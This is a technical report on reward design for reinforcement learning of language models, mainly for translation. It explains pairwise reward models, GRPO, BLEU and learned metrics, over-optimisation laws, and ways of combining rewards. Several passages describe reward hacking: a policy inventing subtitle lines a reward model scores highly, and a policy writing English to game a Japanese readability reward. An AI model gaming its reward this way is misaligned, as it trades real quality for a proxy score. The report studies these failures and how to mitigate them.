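# Combining Learned Preference Rewards with Metric-Based Rewards in Training Language Models

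## The kinds of reward and how they train a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, writes a text, and some procedure turns the text into a number, called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that texts like the highly rewarded ones become more probable. Developers usually do this after pretraining, when the model already writes fluently, to make it better at following instructions, solving problems or translating. In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute because a program can check the answer. A translation or summary has many good versions, and no simple rule separates them from bad ones, so the reward has to come from a stand-in for human judgement.

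Take the Japanese sentence 猫がマットの上に座っていた, and suppose that a professional has translated it as "the cat sat on the mat". Japanese has no articles, and the verb form here fits both "sat" and "was sitting". A policy in training writes four versions:

- the cat sat on a mat
- a cat was sitting on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat and purred
- the cat sat on the hat

A bilingual reader would accept the first two translations, object to the one with the purring and reject the one with the hat, but no reader could score translations fast enough for training. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning for translation, used 13,130 training examples and sampled eight translations for each. Even this small run required scoring about 105,000 translations in some 13 hours. The scoring therefore has to be automatic, and the available scorers differ in what they were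 trained on, the inputs they take, and what their scores mean.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Annotators find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. A preference dataset therefore usually consists of triples: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden positive strength *p*, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is *i*'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* makes that share depend only on the difference between the two scores:

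$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the model gives "the cat sat on a mat" a score of 3 and "a cat was sitting on the mat" a score of 2. It then predicts that annotators prefer the first sentence 73% of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

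A pairwise reward model is a neural network that produces these scores. Developers typically take a language model and attach a small output layer that gives one number once the network has read the prompt and the whole answer. For each training pair the network scores both answers, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. A pair ranked correctly by a margin of one point costs 0.31, a tie costs 0.69, and a pair ranked the wrong way round by one point costs 1.31. Training lowers the average cost by pulling the two scores apart in the right direction. Nowhere does the data supply a target value for a single answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it as a convenience: the objective needs no absolute labels, only pairs in the right order. The plain loss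 also takes no account of whether the annotator found the choice close or obvious. Meta's developers added a margin for this to the loss for Llama 2, based on graded ratings, but Lambert notes that most reward models use the standard loss and nothing more.

Once trained, the network can score a single answer without comparing it to another. This score is the preference reward. Its zero point is arbitrary, and it reproduces the annotators' errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who favours confident answers even when they are false. The choices between answers don't have to be made by people. In *RIVAL*, a study of subtitle translation, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built their first pairs by taking GPT-4o's translation as the better one and a smaller model's as the worse.

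### From scores to updates

Whatever the source of the score, an algorithm has to update the policy in response to it. The most relevant one here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Feng and colleagues use it, as do Li and colleagues. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, to train general instruction-following with a translation metric as the reward. Because the algorithm is broadly the same in all three, differences between the rewards are easier to see.

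GRPO samples a group of *G* answers to one prompt from the current policy and scores each of them. It then computes for every answer an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a pairwise reward model gives the four cat sentences above scores of 3, 2, 1 and −2, in that order. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The update makes the two good translations more probable and the sentence with the hat less probable. It neither reinforces nor discourages the sentence with the purring cat, because that sentence's score equals the mean. In a group with a lower mean, the update would have reinforced it.

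Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO omits the critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs rewards to vary within the group. For problems with right and wrong answers, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if every sample in a group succeeds, or every sample fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the reward's units, which has further consequences when the reward is learned.

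The full objective that training maximises is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here *ρᵢ* is the probability of answer *i* under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. *MT-R1-Zero* sets *ε* to 0.2, so making an answer with a positive advantage more probable stops increasing the objective once the answer is 20% more probable than it was when sampled.

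The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed earlier model, usually the one training started from. (The literature calls this the reference model, which is unrelated to a reference translation.) The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages, over texts that the policy itself writes, the log-probability of each text under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model. It is large when the policy often writes texts that the starting model would rarely write. The weight *β* sets how strongly the penalty counts. According to Lambert, a heavier penalty reduces the damage from over-training on a flawed reward at a given distance from the starting model, though it can take more steps to reach that distance. The penalty is optional. Feng and colleagues set *β* to zero after finding that the penalty restricted the policy's exploration of different response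 lengths.

### Scoring against a reference

A metric reward compares the policy's text with a reference, an answer that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. The best-known metric is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for evaluating machine translation. It counts how many of the candidate's word sequences, or n-grams, also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

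The precision *pₙ* is the share of the candidate's sequences of *n* words that the reference also contains. The weights *wₙ* are normally a quarter each, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This cap lowers the one-word precision of "the the the the the the" against "the cat sat on the mat" from 6/6 to 2/6. The brevity penalty BP compares the candidate's length *c* with the reference's length *r*, and is needed because precision alone favours fragments. "The cat sat on" has perfect precision for every *n* from 1 to 4, but the penalty, *e* to the power of −0.5, lowers its score to 0.61.

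Now take "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words match, three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences, and one of its three four-word sequences ("the cat sat on"). The lengths are equal, so the penalty is 1. The product of the four precisions is 1/12, and its fourth root is about 0.54. The same arithmetic for all four candidates gives:

| Candidate | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
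|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.54 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| the cat sat on the mat and purred | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.68 |
| the cat sat on the hat | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |

This order is nearly the reverse of the bilingual reader's. "A cat was sitting on the mat" scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. If GRPO used these scores as rewards, the translation with "hat" would get an advantage of 0.90, while the perfectly acceptable "A cat was sitting on the mat" would get −1.67.

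This example is harsh on BLEU, which was designed to pool counts over a whole test set, where a complete absence of four-word matches is rare. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each text separately. Smoothing helps by replacing a zero count with a small number. For instance, counting half a match raises the score of the sitting-cat candidate from 0 to 0.26, which is still the lowest. Several references help more, because BLEU then takes the highest count of each word sequence in any of them and compares the candidate's length with the closest reference length. With "a cat was sitting on the mat" as a second reference, that candidate would score 1. Chang and colleagues use smoothing, and in one analysis they give BLEU up to five references per instruction, all written by language models. BLEU is crude, but it needs no training and very little computing. They report that scoring with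 it can be up to 48 times faster than with a reward model of eight billion parameters.

The metric chrF, which Popović proposed in 2015, compares sequences of characters, usually up to six characters long, instead of sequences of words. It combines precision with recall, so it penalizes omissions directly. A candidate with "cats" where the reference has "cat" gets partial credit for the word under chrF but none under BLEU.

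### Learned metrics and quality estimation

Both metrics undervalue a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. Learned metrics are meant to recognize such translations. COMET, from 2020, is a neural network that reads the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and predicts the score a human rater would give. The human ratings come from large annotation campaigns. In one common scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, annotators mark each error and its severity, and the marks add up to a score. XCOMET is a later metric in the same family. MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, works on the same principle but predicts an error score, so lower is better and anyone who uses it as a reward has to flip the sign. Its 2024 version works with or without a reference.

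A quality estimation (QE) model does the same job without a reference. COMETKiwi, the QE model in much of the translation work, takes only the source and the translation as input. It can therefore score policy outputs on any source text, and could give "a cat was sitting on the mat" a high score even if nobody had translated the source sentence before. The risk is that the score depends entirely on the network, with no human translation to help lower it when the network processes the source incorrectly.

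QE models and pairwise reward models are easy to confuse because both are neural networks that read an input and an answer, need no reference and return one number. But they have different training targets. A typical learned metric or QE model is trained to match a human score *h*, for example by minimising the squared error (*r* − *h*)². Adding 100 to every output would make that error enormous but leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. So a QE score is meant to measure how good a translation is, while a preference reward only measures how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. In practice, evaluation metrics are often poorly calibrated, as Gehrmann (2025) notes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a survey of both traditions. A gap of a few points need not mean the same thing on two different sentences. Gehrmann also finds that metrics tend to specialise in one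 task, while reward models have to cover everything from translation to the refusal of harmful requests.

The labels used in the literature do not match these distinctions. Feng and colleagues call both BLEU and COMETKiwi a "metric reward", and Li and colleagues call BLEU a "quantitative preference reward" although its formula uses no preferences. In this report, a metric reward always uses a reference, and a mixed reward is any combination of signals, such as the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi that Feng and colleagues try.

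| Signal | What it was trained on | Needs a reference? | Absolute or relative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | Pairs of answers, one marked better | No | Relative |
| BLEU, chrF | Nothing; a fixed formula | Yes | Absolute, but only as closeness to the reference |
| Learned metric with a reference (COMET, XCOMET) | Mainly human quality scores | Yes | Absolute |
| MetricX | Human quality scores | Depends on the version | Absolute |
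| QE model (COMETKiwi) | Human quality scores | No | Absolute |

### Reward hacking, stability and generalisation

Every signal in the table is a proxy for quality, and a policy in training will find ways to raise the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. In the subtitle experiments of Li and colleagues, for example, the policy began to translate lines that did not exist in the source, and the reward model scored the results highly. Metrics with fixed formulas can be hacked too. Gehrmann recalls that when researchers first trained text generators on word-overlap metrics, some systems produced disfluent text with excellent scores.

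The usual sign is that the reward keeps climbing while quality by some other measure rises and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may also score well on new prompts, as long as the score comes from the flawed reward. He reproduces a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

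One cause is distribution shift, the growing difference between the texts a reward model was trained on and those the policy now writes. A reward model trained only on the policy's early mistakes has no examples of its later ones. The same can happen to COMET and COMETKiwi, which were trained on the output of earlier translation systems. BLEU has no training data, so it is not subject to this shift, but the policy can still exploit its formula.

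In this report, training stability means that quality does not fall as training continues. Quality has to be measured by a judge independent of the reward, and often the judge is not fully independent. Feng and colleagues, for example, evaluate their models with BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, but only XCOMET is not also used as a reward. Papers that call training "stable" may instead mean that repeated runs vary little, so that the same recipe with a different random seed produces a model of about the same quality. A reward could make training stable in one sense but not the other, for instance if every run declined in the same way. Few experiments can measure variation between runs, because that takes several complete training runs for each reward.

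A finished model's benchmark scores vary between evaluations, even when the set-up stays the same. Lambert cites measurements from Olmo 3, an open language-model project, in which the standard deviation across repeated evaluations of one model was roughly 0.25 to 1.5 points on most benchmarks. These figures don't include the further variation from retraining the model. If two models trained with different rewards, one run each, score half a point apart, the difference may well be noise.

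Generalisation means performance on an out-of-distribution test, one whose languages or domains are absent from the reinforcement learning data. Feng and colleagues train on Chinese and English and test on English to Japanese, German to English and German to Chinese. Li and colleagues train one set of models on Chinese and English and test on medical texts translated into German. Pretraining very probably included a good deal of German and Japanese, so these tests show whether a reward improves or damages an ability the model already has, much more than whether it can create a new one.

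## Why a reward learned only from comparisons can mislead training

Comparisons give no target value for any single answer, so the training data leaves much of a pairwise reward model's scoring undetermined. Some of this is harmless because GRPO discards it. Training is misled when the reward model wrongly ranks the answers the policy is currently writing, and the usual accuracy tests reveal little about these errors.

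### What the loss leaves undetermined

The arbitrary zero point of a preference reward can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take any function *f* of the prompt and add it to the reward. Both answers in a training pair belong to the same prompt, so *f* cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\big[r(x,y^+)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y^-)+f(x)\big]=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

If a translation of the cat sentence scores 3 and a translation of a legal clause scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to think the first is the better translation. So a developer can't use such scores to find prompts the policy handles badly.

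Comparisons also only loosely determine the scale of the scores. If Δ is the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss on a pair is log(1 + *e*^−Δ), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5, 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and never zero. Once the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so no scale is best and the gaps keep widening until the developer stops training. Disagreement between annotators would limit the gap, but a pair with a single label has none. If ten annotators labeled a pair and seven preferred the first answer, the loss on those labels would be lowest at a gap of 0.85.

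Label smoothing supplies one artificially, by treating each label as if it had a small probability *ε* of being wrong. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, a study of how well reward models generalise, show that this turns the loss into

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\Delta.$$

The second term penalizes wide gaps. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(Δ) = 1 − *ε*, so with the paper's value of *ε* = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises as the gap widens further.

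### What GRPO removes

Suppose two reward models agree except that the second multiplies every score by a positive number *a* and adds an offset *b* that depends on the prompt. Within a group of answers to one prompt, the mean becomes *a* times the old mean plus *b*, and the standard deviation becomes *a* times the old one. The advantage is then

$$\frac{(a r_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{a\,\operatorname{std}(r)}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

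exactly as before. The offset cancels in the subtraction and the scale in the division. Neither gap in the training data can therefore mislead GRPO when the preference reward is the only reward.

However, the division can amplify noise. For the four cat sentences, scores of 2.003, 2.002, 2.001 and 1.998 give the same advantages as the earlier scores of 3, 2, 1 and −2. If the answers in a group are about equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the policy still gets a full-sized update, in a direction set by the noise.

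GRPO's normalisation keeps only the order of the scores within the group and their relative spacing, so a preference reward can mislead training only by getting one of these wrong. In the worst case, the order is wrong and the update makes the poorer answers more probable.

### Accuracy on the wrong pairs

Developers usually judge a reward model by the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly. How informative this accuracy is depends on who wrote the answers. Suppose every preferred answer comes from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model that writes stilted English. A reward model can then score 100% by measuring fluency alone. All four cat sentences are fluent, so this model would have no sound basis for ranking them and might well rank the hat sentence above the mat sentence. In *RIVAL*, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy still failed as a guide for training.

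Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured the difference directly. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for human judgement, and trained five new reward models on its preferences. The five differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs were answers by the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The pairs for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

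| Prompts with pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

The reward model that is most accurate on the public pairs is the least accurate on the policy's answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Razin and colleagues report that training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

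Even a reward model that ranks the relevant answers accurately can train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that training also depends on reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. To test this, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance, and it improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate ones. Early in training, a learned reward model even did better than ArmoRM itself, though its benefit levelled off sooner with longer training.

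This result may apply differently to GRPO. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from the reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and the theorem also concerns the undivided reward. Razin and colleagues say the implications hold for GRPO too. But GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which undoes any uniform compression of the scores, so low variance should slow learning less and magnify noise more.

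### Noisy labels and unfamiliar answers

Some wrong rankings come from the annotators. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, each time with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten score gaps between the preferred and rejected response in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap contradicted the label, even though the models had trained on those pairs. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

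They then sorted a validation set by average gap and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, but on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but agreement that far below 50% suggests that most of the original labels in the second group were wrong.

Random errors do less damage than one might expect from these numbers, because they partly average out over a large dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels in a set of 300,000 simulated comparisons. Their relation between the amount of data and the achievable quality still held, with a slightly looser fit. The noise was mild, since it mostly changed labels on pairs that were nearly tied. A bias that annotators share is worse. If most of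 them favour confident answers, more labels only teach the reward model that preference more thoroughly, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

Other errors appear only when the reward model is used on text unlike its training data. *GRAM* compares two designs in this setting. A discriminative reward model, the usual kind, reads one answer and gives it a score. A generative one is a language model that reads both answers and predicts the letter "A" or "B" for the better one. With the same 400,000 training pairs and the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the discriminative version was more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, by 69.3% to 66.8%. On RewardBench, a benchmark from other sources, the generative version was more accurate, by 80.0% to 74.1%. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the pairwise loss gives such a strong signal that a capable network overfits to it. Their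 own generative model, also called GRAM, first learns to write pairs of answers without any preference labels. It reached 70.4% on the new pairs from the same dataset and 85.1% on RewardBench.

Generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing between two answers, can choose correctly even when the critique is flawed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with people's and found that the model's critique was flawed in 20–30% of the cases where it chose the right answer. With only two options, a model can often guess correctly, and a binary label rewards the guess as much as a sound judgement. RewardBench accuracy may therefore overstate how well these models would rank a policy's answers, which RewardBench doesn't contain in any case.

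### Over-optimisation curves

The standard way to see the combined effect of these errors is to plot true quality against how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with a simulation. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human annotators and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the curve follows

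$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where *R* is the gain in gold score, and *α* and *β* depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, for instance, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55. A developer who watches only the proxy score sees no sign of either point.

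The same rise and fall appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

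More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows like the square root of log *n*, and *M* comparisons can give information about at most 2*M* answers. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because the ceiling on the benefit grows like the square root of log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the ceiling for 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

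Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It explained 97–99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the square root comes from the larger two. The tests chose among, or reweighted, answers that the starting model had already written, without training a policy, so the law describes what selection can achieve. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policy training as future work.

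Selection alone can lower answer quality. The highest-scoring of many candidates tends to be one whose score is mistakenly high, and the error can grow with the number of candidates. In the *GRAM* experiments, each reward model picked the best of up to 244 answers, and a separately trained "oracle" model judged the choice. For the baseline reward models, quality began to fall beyond a KL divergence of 3, which corresponds to choosing from about 54 candidates. With PPO, where the policy also learns to write new kinds of answer, the oracle's scores for the baselines fell early in training while the baselines' own scores kept rising. For GRAM, both scores rose together. The oracle was itself a reward model, so these results would not reveal any mistakes it shared with the others.

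### The rival diagnosis: Pref-GRPO

The explanations so far involve wrong rankings. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the problem to the way GRPO uses scores. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, against reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160, although the reward was still rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

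They attribute the failure to the division by the standard deviation. Images for the same prompt get nearly the same score, so the division turns trivial differences into large advantages, and the policy learns whatever quirk of the reward model produced those differences. They call this an "illusory advantage". As evidence, they note that HPSv2, whose scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, failed sooner. Their remedy is to have a model compare every pair of images in the group and to reward each image by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. On their own benchmark, this raised the score from 63.6 with UnifiedReward to 69.5, and the visible artefacts disappeared.

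That comparison changes both the objective and the judge, because the pairwise judge is a different model from UnifiedReward. Separating the two explanations requires changing only the objective, which can be done by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, since this preserves their ranking exactly. The conversion should fix most of the problem if magnified scores are the cause. If the cause is wrong rankings, it should help little, and a better judge should help much more.

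*Pref-GRPO* includes this test. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates raised the benchmark score from 63.6 to 64.3, and switching to the pairwise judge added the remaining 5.1 points. The better judge therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the improvement from conversion is so small that it could be noise, since the table gives no spread over repeated runs. The paper concludes that the change of objective is what stabilises training. The images support this better than the scores do, as the paper reports that conversion alone substantially reduced the dark drift.

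If it does, the reason can't be quite the one the paper gives. Converting the scores of the cat sentences gives win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as it does for any four answers without ties, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This happens whether the original scores were 3, 2, 1 and −2 or differed only in the third decimal place, so trivial differences still produce a full-sized update. Win rates do spread more widely than the raw scores, as the paper stresses, but GRPO divides out that spread. The conversion does reduce the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, the size used for FLUX, a single image with an extreme score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, whereas the top-ranked image under win rates gets 1.53. That could well slow a drift towards dark pictures if the darkest image in each group tends to score far above the rest.

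GRPO's division may make over-optimisation worse, but it isn't the root cause, because over-optimisation also happens under algorithms that don't normalise within each group. Razin and colleagues saw the true reward level off and sometimes fall under RLOO. The *GRAM* baselines declined under PPO, with rewards standardised over the previous thousand scores instead of within a group. A study of images can't show whether the scores of language reward models cluster as tightly as those of image models.

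### What a fixed metric could add

If wrong rankings are the main problem, a second signal helps to the extent that it correctly ranks the policy's current answers where the reward model doesn't. A metric such as BLEU could plausibly do this because distribution shift doesn't affect its formula and its scores have a ceiling. A translation identical to the reference gets the maximum score of 1. If every answer in a group scored 1, the rewards would tie and the update would stop, whereas a reward model would nearly always give the answers slightly different scores, which training would then magnify. A QE model has no reference to compare against, and policies have learned to hack QE models too.

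The reference also limits some ways of gaming a reward model. If a translation includes lines that aren't in the source, it adds words that the reference doesn't contain, so its precision falls however highly a reward model scores it.

A fixed metric can still rank outputs wrongly. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", BLEU ranks "the cat sat on the hat" above "a cat was sitting on the mat" throughout training. GRPO removes the offset and scale of both metric and preference rewards, so bounding a metric's score doesn't protect against a wrong ranking, and small differences in word overlap between equally good translations are magnified too. A metric also can't reward quality that the reference lacks, and once the policy translates better than the reference's author, further improvements start to lower its reward.

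## Ways of combining rewards and what the arithmetic does

GRPO's normalisation makes the scale of a single reward irrelevant. When a developer adds BLEU to a preference reward, however, GRPO normalises only their total, so their relative scale matters. If longer training of the reward model doubles the gaps between its scores, BLEU's influence relative to the preference reward halves, even though people's preferences between translations have not changed.

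### The weighted sum

The usual method is to multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add up the results:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

In dialogue experiments, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gave a weight of 0.25 to METEOR, a metric that matches words with a reference, and 0.75 to a check that the reply had the same intent as the reference. The weights were chosen by testing on validation data. Mixtures can include more rewards; Google used five to train its translation model TranslateGemma.

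Suppose a policy writes four translations of one sentence, and they get these scores:

| Answer | Preference score | BLEU | Plain sum | Standardised preference | Standardised BLEU | Sum of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 0.20 | 6.30 | 1.25 | −1.39 | −0.14 |
| B | 5.2 | 0.35 | 5.55 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.30 | 4.30 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.67 |
| D | 2.7 | 0.45 | 3.15 | −1.41 | 1.39 | −0.02 |

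The plain sum ranks them A, B, C, D, just as the preference reward does alone. GRPO turns the sums into advantages of 1.23, 0.60, −0.44 and −1.39. BLEU hardly changes the update because its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.09 within the group, compared with 1.28 for the preference scores. Giving BLEU five times the weight of the preference reward still leaves the order unchanged. B overtakes A only when the weight on BLEU exceeds 6, and D comes first only above 25. A reward's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by its spread within the group, rather than on its nominal weight alone.

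In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive this influence as the correlation between a reward and the advantage. With any weights already included in the rewards, it is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

where *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of reward *i* and *σ* that of the total. For the four answers, the correlation is above 0.99 for the preference reward and −0.84 for BLEU. The two rewards largely disagree about this group, so training on the plain sum would push the policy towards answers with lower BLEU.

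### Normalising each reward first

*MO-GRPO* instead standardises every reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

With equal weights, the order of the four answers becomes B, D, A, C, so the top answer is now B, which does fairly well on both rewards. In this group, standardising has the same effect on the order as a weight of 14.2 on BLEU in the plain sum, but the equivalent weight will be different in the next group. Both rewards now have a correlation of 0.27 with the advantage, which is low because the two rewards are negatively correlated. If they were uncorrelated, it would be 0.71.

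Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with models of about three billion parameters. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the model before training, considering both accuracy and readability.

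| Model | Reward treatment | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | Sum, then normalise | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Normalise, then sum | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | Sum, then normalise | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Normalise, then sum | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

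jReadability varied more within a group than BLEURT, and with the plain sum it took over. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in the end it avoided Japanese altogether and wrote English, which got a readability score of 0.99 in one example. The normalised version avoided this. So did a simpler method that estimated each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and kept them fixed. Getting the scales roughly right seems to matter more than recomputing them for every group, though Ichihara and colleagues warn that these statistics differ between text domains.

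Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same formula and add a second normalisation across the whole training batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable as the number of rewards grows. They first applied it to tool calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured how closely the call matched a correct one, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers averaged 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice the size, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher with GDPO.

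Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation left accuracy about the same, at 29.3%, but no answer had the correct format. This is probably because the format reward then never had more than a small influence. With the division, the format reward gets a full-sized update in any group whose answers tie on correctness.

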